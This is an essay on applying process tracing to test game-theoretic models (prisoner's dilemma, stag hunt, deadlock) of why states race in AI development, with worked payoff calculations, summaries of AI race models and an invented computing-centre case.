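# Process tracing as a test of racing and assurance models in states' AI decisions

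## Process tracing and the models it is asked to test

Process tracing is a method political scientists use to work out why something happened in a single case. The researcher gathers evidence from inside the case, such as who believed what, who argued for what and which decision came first, and uses it to judge between rival explanations. The method suits a question about artificial intelligence (AI) that game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can state precisely but cannot answer. Two states both speed up their AI development, and each knows the other is doing so. Leaders on both sides may want a lead and be willing to push on even if the rival stopped, or they may prefer that everyone slow down and push on only because they doubt the rival will. An observer who knows only that both states raced cannot tell which explanation is right.

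### Evidence from inside a case

The term "process tracing" comes from cognitive psychology in the United States around 1970, where it referred to techniques for studying the intermediate steps in a person's reasoning. The political scientist Alexander George borrowed it in 1979 to explain historical events. *Process Tracing* (Bennett and Checkel, 2015), which recounts this history, defines the method broadly as the analysis of evidence on "processes, sequences, and conjunctures of events within a case", whether to develop hypotheses or to test them. Testing matters most for game models, so process tracing here means examining evidence from within one case to judge which causal mechanism produced its outcome. A mechanism is the chain of beliefs, incentives and choices that leads from a cause to an outcome.

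Bennett and Checkel argue that researchers can't observe a mechanism directly, only the traces it should leave. They give the example of fifty dominoes lying flat in a row on a table. The first domino may have knocked over the rest, or somebody may have bumped the table. To find out which happened, a researcher could ask whether anyone heard a succession of clicks, or look at how the fallen dominoes lie against each other. Social scientists use the term equifinality when several different causes can each produce the same outcome.

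In process tracing, a case is one instance of a class of events, such as one government's decision to restrict chip exports. Within-case evidence comes from the period, place and subject that define the case, and can include minutes, drafts, budgets, speeches and the order of events. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, adds that the evidence has to be diagnostic, meaning that the researcher selects and interprets it in light of particular hypotheses. A chronology of AI policy that fits every explanation equally well does little to help the researcher choose between them.

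In a statistical comparison, by contrast, the researcher scores many cases on the same variables and checks which variables move together. AI races offer hardly any cases to score, and the variables that matter most (what leaders wanted and what they expected of the rival) are not in any ready-made data set. Even with more data, different motives could produce the same correlation. If one state's AI spending rises whenever its rival's does, that state may want a lead or may fear being left behind. Collier lists reciprocal causation and spurious correlation among the problems that process tracing can help with. Both are likely here, since each state may be reacting to the other, or a technical breakthrough may have led both to spend more.

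Lorentzen, Fravel and Paine (2016), in *Qualitative Investigation of Theoretical Models*, argue for pairing process tracing with game theory. A formal model specifies who chooses, in what order, with what information and for what ends, and a researcher can look for each of these in a record. Many modellers do this informally. In six leading journals between 2006 and 2013, Lorentzen and colleagues found 182 articles that presented a formal model of a topic in international relations or comparative politics. Of the 128 with any empirical component, 72 offered qualitative evidence, often apologetically. Because every model simplifies, they propose that researchers ask whether a model is a useful guide to a given case rather than whether it is literally true.

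Process tracing faces a philosophical objection, which Wang (2026) calls the problem of evaluating causal relationships within a case. To claim that mistrust made a government race is to claim that it would have held back with more trust, and a record of actual events seems to be the wrong place to look for evidence of what would have happened. The objection has at least a partial answer for decisions, because officials weigh alternatives before they choose and sometimes write down the comparison. However, that comparison is only their own forecast of what they would have done.

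### The payoffs

The usual models reduce the contest to two states that each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers below show how much one state's leaders value each result. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| This state | The rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Races | Holds back | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 | 4 |
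| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named for two suspects who would both do well by staying silent, though each does better by informing on the other. The stag hunt comes from a parable of Rousseau's in which hunters will catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but the stag escapes if any of them leaves to chase a rabbit. In the table, the two games differ only in the payoff for racing while the rival holds back. That payoff is 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 in the stag hunt, compared with 4 for mutual restraint in both games.

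Let p be the probability that a government's leaders assign to the rival holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected value of holding back is 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p, and that of racing is 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p. Holding back would be as good as racing only if p were 2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even leaders who are certain that the rival will hold back do better to race, because racing is then worth 5 and holding back is worth 4.

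In the stag hunt, holding back is again worth 4p, but racing is worth only 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. Leaders who put the chance at 60% will therefore race (2.6 against 2.4), even though mutual restraint is the result they want most. If both governments reason this way, both race and both get 2, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The 2/3 threshold depends on the payoffs chosen. It equals the loss from being the only one to hold back (2 − 0), divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from racing against a restrained rival (4 − 3). If leaders think that falling behind would be ruinous, and value it at −6 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 8/9. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses the parable to make this point. A hunter who will starve if he does not eat today is likely to go after the rabbit,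 even if he prefers venison and has a high level of trust in his companions. Similarly, a government can race even when it has considerable trust in its rival.

### Who decides what the payoffs are

Writers on AI have modelled much the same contest as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt. Root's (2026) paper for the research organisation RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with the United States and China in a single-shot prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation would bring the most growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Babic and Wong (2026), in an opinion piece for Fortune, think that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt, in which the stag is partly the avoidance of shared mistakes, such as an escalation that starts when one side overestimates the threat from the other. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's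 Dilemma* accepts that the nuclear arms race might have been a prisoner's dilemma but says that the AI race is not.

Argument of this sort settles little, because the author chooses the payoffs and the payoffs determine which game is being played. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI systems, includes one in which a defence minister negotiates limits on autonomous weapons. The scenario is a prisoner's dilemma because the minister ranks accelerating while the rival "genuinely" limits itself as the best outcome. If the minister ranked that outcome second, below mutual limits, the scenario would be a stag hunt.

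The more mathematical model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also depends on what leaders care about. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a rivalry coefficient. A state that slows down alone loses security, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A prisoner's dilemma also requires both states to prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. But if both have capability m, each has security of (1 − ψ)m, which grows with m when ψ is below 1, so states that cared only about security would prefer that both race. The paper gets its dilemma by comparing the race with a safety optimum that the security formula leaves out, and algebra can't establish whether real leaders give that safety risk any weight.

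Leaders act on the payoffs they perceive, which may differ from the real ones. An essay in Lawfare summarises a common argument for racing, that the first nation to build smarter-than-human AI will dominate the world, possibly forever, and rejects every step of it. Even if the rebuttal is sound, explaining a decision requires knowing whether the people who made it believed the argument.

Jervis reprints one record of such a ranking, a British army memorandum of 1903 on railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If both Britain and Russia built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The author recommends building but never mentions the possibility that neither side builds,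 an omission that Jervis thinks strongly biased the analysis. The complaint about wasted money suggests that the author liked mutual building less than the status quo. But he never compared a railway built by Britain alone with no railways at all, so a historian cannot infer from the memorandum whether he saw a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, which differ on that comparison.

### Deadlock

A government may also prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. The deadlock column of the table therefore swaps the values 4 and 2 from the prisoner's dilemma, and racing beats holding back by 5 to 2 against a restrained rival and by 4 to 0 against a racing one. Leaders race in both games, but only those in a prisoner's dilemma would sign a binding treaty of mutual restraint if they could get one.

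In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) urges analysts who observe conflict to consider deadlock before they ask why a mutual interest went unrealised, passing on advice from Harrison Wagner. Game theorists have paid deadlock little attention because nothing about it is puzzling. If leaders in even one of the two states prefer the race, goodwill in the other cannot produce an agreement that both want.

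Under the racing hypothesis, decision-makers push ahead because they prefer to do so whether or not the rival holds back, as in both the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock. Under the assurance hypothesis, they prefer mutual restraint to a lead and push ahead only because they doubt that the rival will hold back, as in the stag hunt with p below the threshold.

### What verification can change

The difference matters for arms control. Suppose inspectors proved that a rival had stopped training more powerful AI systems. In the stag hunt, this would raise p past the threshold, making restraint the better choice without changing what leaders want. Jervis makes a similar point about inspection in general, arguing that it helps when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, racing would still yield 5 and restraint 4. If anything, leaders would learn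 that they could get the larger payoff by racing.

Verification alone cannot change that choice, but it can help sustain restraint when governments interact repeatedly. Fearon recounts in a paper on models of arming that Cold War theorists used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to represent the possibility of an arms control agreement. If each government will race for good once it catches the other racing, a government compares a payoff of 4 in every round from restraint with 5 now and 2 in each later round from racing. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, restraint is the better choice when d is at least 1/3. If the cheating stays hidden for one extra round, d has to be at least about 0.58. Quick detection therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, which is consistent with Oye's observation that the threat of reprisal weakens when states cannot reliably detect defection.

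According to Oye, repetition helps only if the payoffs stay roughly the same from round to round, and he treats a surprise attack, where the attacker has the advantage, as close to a single play. Leaders who believe that the first state to build smarter-than-human AI wins permanently are in much the same position, because for them there may be no later round in which to punish anyone.

The other possibility is to reduce what a state gains by racing alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that states would verify through AI hardware, and concludes that they would probably be more stable because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. This holds only if the agreement deals with the risks that prompted it. In the table, cutting the value of racing alone from 5 to 3 turns the prisoner's dilemma into the stag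 hunt, where reassurance can work. A negotiator who assumes the game is already a stag hunt may skip this step and offer inspections to a government that wants the lead.

### The domestic rival

Under both hypotheses so far, leaders respond to what the rival does or might do. Under the domestic-interests hypothesis, the decision comes instead from firms, agencies or electoral incentives, and leaders invoke the rival mainly to justify it. This idea is old in the study of arms races. Jervis observes that cooperation becomes especially hard when pressure from a military-industrial complex makes arms valuable for their own sake. Oye notes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when cancelling it would be a response to a move by the rival.

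This explanation is easy to confuse with deadlock, because if contractors and ministries have enough influence, the government as a whole may act as though it preferred mutual racing to mutual restraint. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the rival gave up AI altogether. Leaders who wanted a lead over that rival would no longer have a reason to hurry, but an agency that wanted a bigger budget would still want one and would need a new argument for it. Lorentzen and colleagues complain that scholars who introduce a formal model often test it only against other formal models, if they test it against any alternative. Such a comparison would leave out domestic interests, which is a good reason to include them as a competing explanation throughout and to work out what evidence each hypothesis should leave inside a government.

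The two states may also fit different hypotheses. If one government is in a stag hunt but knows that its rival's leaders want the lead regardless, it should put p near zero and race too. Good evidence that officials in Washington acted out of mistrust would therefore not show what officials in Beijing wanted, so each government needs its own case study.

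## What each model predicts inside a government

To use a game such as the stag hunt in a case study, a researcher has to work out what evidence to expect in the files. Lorentzen and colleagues offer a checklist for this, which begins by separating a model's assumptions from its implications. In the stag hunt, the assumptions are that leaders prefer mutual restraint to a lead but think the rival is not likely enough to hold back. The model implies that they will race, care about anything that bears on the rival's intentions, and stop if they become confident enough that the rival will hold back. These are observable implications, meaning things that should appear in the record if the hypothesis is true.

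A model's assumptions also need evidence. In the survey of 182 modelling articles, 23% used qualitative evidence to justify a key assumption, and 18% included a detailed case study, which averaged almost four pages.

### Criticising an assumption

Lorentzen and colleagues argue that the best way to criticize a model is to replace the disputed assumption with one that matches the case more closely and significantly changes the model's conclusions. They reject two other standards. The economist Milton Friedman thought that researchers should judge a model only by its predictions. Lorentzen and colleagues object that this doesn't help researchers choose between models that explain the same facts. The political scientist Robert Bates and his co-authors, who combined game theory with historical narrative in the 1990s, wanted assumptions to fit the facts. Lorentzen and colleagues respond that every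 model simplifies, so every model would fail this standard.

Presidents surely don't multiply payoffs by probabilities, but a president who weighs the same risks roughly and by instinct will usually make the same choice, so an objection to this assumption fails the second part of the standard. An objection to the single prize is stronger. Most AI race models assume one finish line and one winner, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that scholars tend not to classify AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. If the officials in a case expected many modest advantages from AI, the single prize is the wrong assumption for that case. Correcting it would also change the conclusion, since leaders have less reason to cut corners for a smaller prize.

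### Measures, rivals and cases

Under the checklist, researchers should also measure key variables in more than one way. Lorentzen and colleagues show that a case study of the Korean War gives different answers depending on whether its author measures power by the troops near the battlefield or by whole armies. An AI lead is at least as hard to measure. One state may have the best model while the other has more chips or uses AI more widely in its army. A researcher who wants to know whether officials thought they were ahead should find out which of these the officials were counting.

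Another step is to compare the model with a stated alternative, using cases where the two disagree. Lorentzen and colleagues illustrate this with two models of democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson expect wealthy elites to fear redistribution wherever inequality is high. Dunning expects the same, except where oil or other natural wealth can pay for public spending. Sorting countries by high or low inequality and high or low resource wealth gives four types, and the models disagree only about unequal countries with plenty of resources, such as Venezuela, which Dunning studied. Finding what he predicted in any of the other three types would have given little reason to prefer his model.

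The racing and assurance models both predict that leaders will race while the rival is visibly racing. Their predictions differ once leaders have some reason to think that the rival might stop, so the most useful episodes are those in which a rival offers a pause, an intelligence agency revises its estimate of the rival, or an official receives a proposed verification scheme.

### What the AI race models assume

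*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later papers extend. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team regards losing as being as bad as a disaster.

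For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own; 33% if each knows only its own capability; and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. Under full information, a leader with a rival close behind gains a lot by skipping precautions, whereas one with a comfortable lead can take precautions and still stay ahead. But the risk can also be higher when each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, it is 56% in that case and 42% under full information.

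A researcher applying this model would look for safety requirements that officials loosened after learning how close the rival was. But every team in the model tries to build the AI and decides only how carefully, so a researcher cannot use the model to determine whether a government would have been willing to stop.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this structure, but applies it to two states and adds luck. The better performer is more likely to win but not certain to, and its odds depend on a parameter m, called decisiveness. If one state's net performance is 0.2 higher, it wins about 55% of the time when m is 1 and about 88% of the time when m is 10. Greater decisiveness usually means more danger, because a small gain from cutting corners then greatly improves a state's odds of winning. Decisiveness also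 determines whether openness helps. In the paper's main numerical example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that.

They predict from this that states will put safety ahead of winning early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which efforts will pay off. Their evidence is that physicists kept publishing important results on nuclear fission until a bomb began to look achievable. This is suggestive at best, because physicists normally publish their results and the early openness may not have been any government's choice. Minutes in which officials argued for more caution because the science was uncertain would be much better evidence.

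*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gain technical knowledge over time. In each period, they decide whether to deploy the technology now or wait until they understand it better. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, but both get −1 if there is a disaster. Since e is below 1, both states would rather lose than share a disaster. The model therefore would not fit officials who wrote that defeat by the rival would be worse than a catastrophe for everyone.

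In the paper's model, a state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that is level. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to have a chance, the laggard gambles on deploying early, but a laggard with little chance waits. Safety research can also backfire. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both states deploy whatever their position if each deployment at full capability carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. If the risk is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither deploys at full capability, so making the technology somewhat safer may tempt states to use it.

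In a footnote, Stafford and colleagues report that when the incentives to trade safety for performance are in a middle range, players hold back from riskier deployment if and only if they expect the other player to do so. This is the assurance hypothesis within a race model, so a researcher using process tracing can't classify a government as a racer just because a race model fits the case.

### One belief, two hypotheses

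The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes this point more fully. In its model, two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing gives the winner a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. C is the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1 (where the winner takes everything), and σ is uncertainty about the technology.

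For two equally capable states, with s = 0.85 as the safety level of a racer and B = (1 − s)/σ, their formulas reduce to two thresholds:

- A state pauses if the rival pauses when C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.
- A state pauses even if the rival races when C ≥ sW(e^B − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. With W = 1 and σ = 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.76 and 2.16. Leaders who rate the harm from losing control at half the value of a safe win will race whatever the rival does. Leaders who rate it at 1.5 times that value will pause provided the rival does, and those who rate it at 3 times will pause regardless. If the winner's advantage is only 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.23 and 1.22.

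A government could therefore move from racing to assurance because its leaders became more worried about losing control, even if their view of the rival stayed the same. This makes briefings on AI accidents almost as important to a case study as briefings on China or the United States. Researchers also need to know the date of each piece of evidence, because a memo written before a serious accident may not show what leaders thought after it.

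Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters by AI researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the creation of government AI safety institutes. Most of this is evidence of what researchers and voters think. The declaration and the institutes are acts of governments, but a government can sign a declaration or open an institute while still ranking a lead first. None of this evidence shows what value of C leaders had in mind when they decided how fast to go.

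The predictions also depend on who a disaster would harm. In these models it harms everyone, but *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race, assigns the risk only to the player who ignores safety. Officials who think that way would see a reckless rival as mainly a danger to itself and have less reason to want it to slow down. A researcher should therefore check whether officials discussed an accident in the rival's laboratories as a threat to their own country.

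*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh of two firms under a common risk of disaster, in which hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a moderate pace. Leaders who want restraint should therefore worry about secret programmes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Participants' fear of falling behind and their opponents' behaviour helped drive unsafe choices, so risk preferences alone did not explain them. The experiment makes conditional behaviour plausible, although its participants did not have to deal with ministries, lobbyists or intelligence agencies.

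### What to look for in the record

The table sets out what each of the three hypotheses implies for the inside of a government.

| Evidence | Racing | Assurance | Domestic interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to intelligence agencies | How big is the gap, and what would widen it? | Does the rival mean to hold back, and could it cheat unseen? | What threat would justify the programme? |
| Options discussed | Ways to go faster; restraint only under a binding treaty, if at all | Conditional pauses, trial limits, private approaches to the rival | Subsidies, contracts, relief from regulation |
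| News that the rival is behind | Press on, perhaps more carefully | Less urgency; some officials suggest slowing down | Sponsors dispute the news or find another threat |
| Credible news that the rival will stop | Take the lead | Stop too | Carry on with a new justification |
| Verification | Little interest outside an enforceable deal | Officials seek it and accept inspections in return | Firms and agencies resist inspections of their own work |
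| Who initiates the policy | Leaders or security officials | Leaders or security officials, after debate about the rival's intentions | Firms or agencies, often before anyone mentions the rival |

Some rows separate the hypotheses better than others. Questions to intelligence agencies are weak evidence on their own, because a government that would prefer to stop still needs to know how much it would lose by stopping alone. The questions are more informative if officials keep asking about intentions after they have a good estimate of capabilities.

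News that the rival is behind is also hard to interpret. A rival can be behind and still be trying as hard as it can, and Stafford and colleagues give a reason to fear such a rival. Programmes also take time to stop. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount how the United States built long-range missiles in the belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The continued build-up counts against the view that Americans were only trying to catch up. But leaders who wanted a lead, contractors who wanted orders and officials who still feared a later Soviet surge could all have supported it, so researchers need to read the numbers alongside the arguments that people made at the time.

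The options row should allow for bargains other than a mutual pause. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A government that discussed such a swap may have wanted restraint from its rival while keeping its own lead, so a researcher should read the terms before counting the discussion as evidence of assurance.

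The order of events matters most in testing the domestic-interests hypothesis. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the language of an arms race leads governments to defer or dilute concrete constraints on AI while professing support for responsible AI. This benefits firms that dislike regulation, but a government that sincerely wanted a lead might also drop rules that slowed its firms. The domestic explanation would look much stronger if a company had asked for the same exemption two years earlier on grounds of cost, and the rival was cited only after that request failed. A request that began with a security official would count against it, though not decisively, because officials also have budgets to defend.

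### "We must stay ahead"

When several hypotheses all predict a piece of evidence, they are observationally equivalent with respect to it, and finding it cannot separate them. An example in AI policy is the statement "We must stay ahead." Leaders who want a lead would say it, and so would leaders who want everyone to slow down but do not trust the rival to do so. An agency asking for money or a firm asking for looser rules would also say it, whether or not they believed it. Collecting more such statements does not solve the problem. Statements of fear have the same weakness, because a leader may fear losing a prize or being the only one to show restraint.

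Better evidence is a statement of what the speaker would do if the rival behaved differently. For example, a president's adviser might write in a private memorandum, "If we could check that they had stopped, we should stop as well." The assurance hypothesis predicts this advice. It makes little sense under the racing hypothesis, because a state whose rival has stopped can win by continuing. It is also hard to explain under the domestic-interests hypothesis, since an agency protecting its programme would be unlikely to volunteer the condition for ending it.

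The exact wording of officials' statements matters because leaders in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt would sign a binding treaty. "We would accept a binding ban" is therefore evidence only against deadlock. Only leaders in a stag hunt would be willing to stop once the rival has verifiably stopped, even if nothing prevented their own government from taking advantage. Most officials will not say this so clearly, and the researcher may have to infer this willingness from whether they spent their time on inspections or on penalties for cheating.

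The strength of the evidence also depends on the audience. A leader who expects the rival to refuse can publicly offer to stop if the rival does, and look reasonable without having to stop. The same condition in secret negotiating instructions is stronger evidence because the government would have had to follow through if the rival accepted. Lorentzen and colleagues recommend using transcript evidence, meaning what decision-makers and those around them said or wrote, to find out what people believed, but warn that speech is also a strategic choice. They add that the absence of a confession proves little, since leaders may have reasons to keep quiet or may never have written down their thoughts.

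Later recollections can also mislead. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Researchers hope to find conditional statements like this. Emery-Xu and colleagues say he wrote it to President Roosevelt, but their source is a 1947 Newsweek article, published two years after Roosevelt died and Hiroshima was bombed. By then Einstein had good reason to regret his part. The remark is evidence of how he remembered his own motives, but it is weak evidence of why the government paid for the bomb.

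### Split governments

All of this treats a government as if it had a single set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limitations of their model, noting that a ruling party plays a strategic game to keep power and that its short-term choices may conflict with the state's long-term interests. Lorentzen and colleagues had earlier accepted that states do not always behave as unitary actors, but argued that showing this reveals very little about whether a model is useful. Under their two-part standard, a critic has to describe the split within the government and show that it changes the model's result.

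The models can often still apply when officials disagree. If the defence ministry wants to race, the foreign ministry wants talks, and a president hears both before deciding, the researcher needs to model only the president's preferences and beliefs. The disagreement may also help the researcher, because officials who disagree have to write down their reasons.

A vote can give a committee preferences that only one of its members holds. Suppose three officials decide by majority. The first has stag hunt preferences, ranking mutual restraint first, then a lead, then mutual racing. The second has prisoner's dilemma preferences, ranking a lead first, then mutual restraint, then mutual racing. The third has deadlock preferences, ranking a lead first, then mutual racing, then mutual restraint. Two of the three prefer a lead to mutual restraint, and two prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing,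 so the committee has prisoner's dilemma preferences. The unitary model describes the committee correctly, but a historian who found only the first official's diary would mistake the case for a stag hunt. If another official with stag hunt preferences replaced the third, the committee would have stag hunt preferences.

The simplification causes serious errors when one part of the government controls what another part believes. Under the earlier stag hunt payoffs, leaders hold back if they think the rival is at least two-thirds likely to show restraint. Suppose that all the available intelligence would lead a president to estimate that likelihood at 75%, but an agency with a large AI budget passes on only the alarming reports, and the president settles on 50%. The president then races out of sincere mistrust. Every document from the president's office supports the assurance hypothesis, even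 though the agency's interests explain the mistrust. A researcher would have to compare the raw reports with the briefings to discover the agency's role.

A pause can also fail when leaders cannot make their own side comply. A president may want a pause and believe that the rival will keep one, but doubt that domestic firms or a military laboratory would obey. The rival may share that doubt and race because of it. Verification at home then matters as much as verification abroad, and a model with one decision-maker on each side omits the main obstacle.

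Some of the models describe actors outside government. Armstrong and colleagues write about development teams, and Fudenberg and Koh about firms. Either model may describe competition between AI companies well. To apply it to a state, a researcher has to show that somebody in the government could set the pace of AI development, for instance by controlling money, chips or permission to deploy. If nobody could, evidence about what officials preferred may be accurate but explain little of what happened.

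## The four tests and what passing or failing them shows

Observable implications differ in how strongly they test a hypothesis. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, judges predictions on two scales, certainty and uniqueness. A prediction is certain if the evidence must turn up when the hypothesis is true, and unique if no other known explanation predicts the same evidence. Combining the scales gives four tests, which Van Evera named. Collier, adapting a table by the political scientist Andrew Bennett, adds how passing or failing each test affects rival explanations.

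| Test | Expected if the hypothesis is true? | Surprising if a rival is true? | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Somewhat | Not very | Helps slightly; rivals slightly weaker | Hurts slightly |
| Hoop | Almost always | No | Keeps the hypothesis alive; rivals somewhat weaker | Eliminates the hypothesis |
| Smoking gun | Not necessarily | Very | Confirms the hypothesis; rivals much weaker | Hurts somewhat |
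| Doubly decisive | Almost always | Very | Confirms the hypothesis and eliminates rivals | Eliminates the hypothesis |

Collier warns that social scientists can seldom eliminate a hypothesis for good, so the stronger entries describe ideal cases.

### One invented case, four tests

The following examples are invented and all use the same case. A government decides in March to build a huge computing centre for training AI, and years later its records become public.

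The president's diary shows three meetings with the heads of AI firms in February. The domestic-interests hypothesis makes such meetings fairly likely, because the firms would have been pressing for the contract. But a president who wanted a lead or feared being left behind would also have wanted to meet the people who could build the centre. The diary is therefore only a straw-in-the-wind test. An empty diary would have been weak evidence against the hypothesis, since firms can also lobby through staff and party donors.

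Suppose a historian claims that the government built the centre to stay ahead of a rival's AI programme. The claim passes a hoop test only if officials knew of the programme, or at least suspected it, before March. If they didn't suspect it until June, the claim fails. If they heard in January, the claim survives but gains little support, because officials who mistrusted the rival would also have known, as would a ministry looking for a threat to cite. The test doesn't apply to a version of the racing hypothesis in which a government wants a lead over a country that hasn't started yet.

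A secret cabinet minute from February records that the leaders would accept a pause if somebody could check that the rival was complying. This is a smoking gun for the assurance hypothesis if leaders determined to race would hardly ever say this in private. Failing to find such a minute would weaken the hypothesis only slightly, because leaders who want a mutual pause may never discuss one if they think checking is impossible.

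A doubly decisive test would require the rival to stop. If inspectors confirmed in April that the rival had closed its centre, the president believed them, and the government could still cancel its own at little cost, leaders with stag hunt preferences would cancel. Leaders who wanted the lead would keep building, as would an agency that wanted the budget. Some doubt would remain, because a president who wanted the lead might also cancel, fearing that the rival would otherwise reopen its centre.

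Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, points out that a doubly decisive test is several tests that share a piece of evidence. Here, the researcher needs one generalisation about leaders who want a lead and another about agencies that want money, and either could be wrong.

Such tests are rare, so Collier suggests combining weaker ones, as Sherlock Holmes does in "Silver Blaze". Holmes rules out two human suspects in a racehorse trainer's death, including the trainer himself, then infers from weaker clues that the horse kicked him. Elimination works only if the list of suspects is complete. A government might also build the centre for prestige, so ruling out two of the three explanations (racing, assurance and domestic interests) would not prove the third.

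### Hard hoops and easy smoking guns

Mahoney qualifies the usual view that passing a hoop test does little to support a hypothesis and failing a smoking-gun test does little to weaken it. He argues that both effects depend on how common the evidence is in general. His example is a study by Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen, who argue that women have relatively high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If so, women there should do well on literacy and life expectancy. They do, and this gives the argument considerable support because such results are unusual in very poor places.

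In the computing-centre case, "officials followed the rival's AI work" is an easy hoop test, since large governments follow most of what their rivals do. "Officials asked whether they could detect a breach of a pause" is a harder hoop test for the assurance hypothesis, because people who have never considered a pause seldom ask that question.

Failing a smoking-gun test weakens a hypothesis more when the kind of evidence sought is common. Suppose the same leaders discussed conditional pauses in most of their other arms decisions, and the minutes are complete. If they never mentioned one before building the centre, that would count heavily against the assurance hypothesis.

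Beach and Pedersen (2013), in *Process-Tracing Methods*, advise researchers who cannot have both certainty and uniqueness to choose certainty, because they learn almost nothing from an unsuccessful search for a smoking gun. They also recommend several independent hoop tests for each part of a mechanism, since a false hypothesis is less likely to pass them all. If five officials learned of the rival's programme from the same report, their accounts count as a single hoop test.

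This advice suits open archives better than recent AI decisions, where secrecy can make a true hypothesis appear to fail. Historians have faced the same problem with the war of 1898. According to Van Evera, some hold that American leaders conspired to start the war to seize the Philippines from Spain. Others reply that no diary, private letter or official archive mentions a conspiracy. To them, the theory has failed a hoop test, but its supporters say that good conspirators often leave no records, which would make the lack of records a straw in the wind.

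Van Evera also warns that a test can be unfairly hard if other forces hide a cause's effects, or if the conditions the cause needs are missing. If a contract obliged the government to finish the computing centre, its failure to cancel the project in April would show little about what its leaders wanted.

### From a motive to a decision

Minutes of a meeting may show what leaders wanted without showing that it affected the outcome. Mahoney separates tests of whether a supposed cause existed from tests of whether it produced the outcome. For the second kind of test, he recommends finding an event between the cause and the outcome. If the cause was necessary for that event, and the event was necessary for the outcome, then the cause was necessary for the outcome. He finds this reasoning in Barrington Moore's account of English democracy. Moore argues that the enclosure of land was necessary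 to destroy the traditional peasantry, and that parliamentary democracy could not have developed while that peasantry remained powerful.

Suppose the rival had offered a mutual pause in February and the cabinet had turned it down. The researcher could ask whether the cabinet would have refused without its mistrust, and whether the centre would have gone ahead if the cabinet had accepted. Both questions are still counterfactual, but each concerns a few people over a few weeks, so the researcher is more likely to find answers in the record. A note showing that ministers were ready to accept until the intelligence chief doubted the rival's word would help answer the first question. But if the ministry had been ready to build the centre under another name whatever the cabinet decided, even sincere mistrust would not explain why the centre went ahead.

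### Kinds of evidence

Beach and Pedersen distinguish four kinds of evidence. Pattern evidence is statistical, such as the number of papers that different agencies produced. Sequence evidence concerns the order of events. Trace evidence proves something merely by existing, as authentic minutes prove that a meeting took place. Account evidence is the content of what people said or wrote. Any of these can be used in any test, but each suits some tests better than others.

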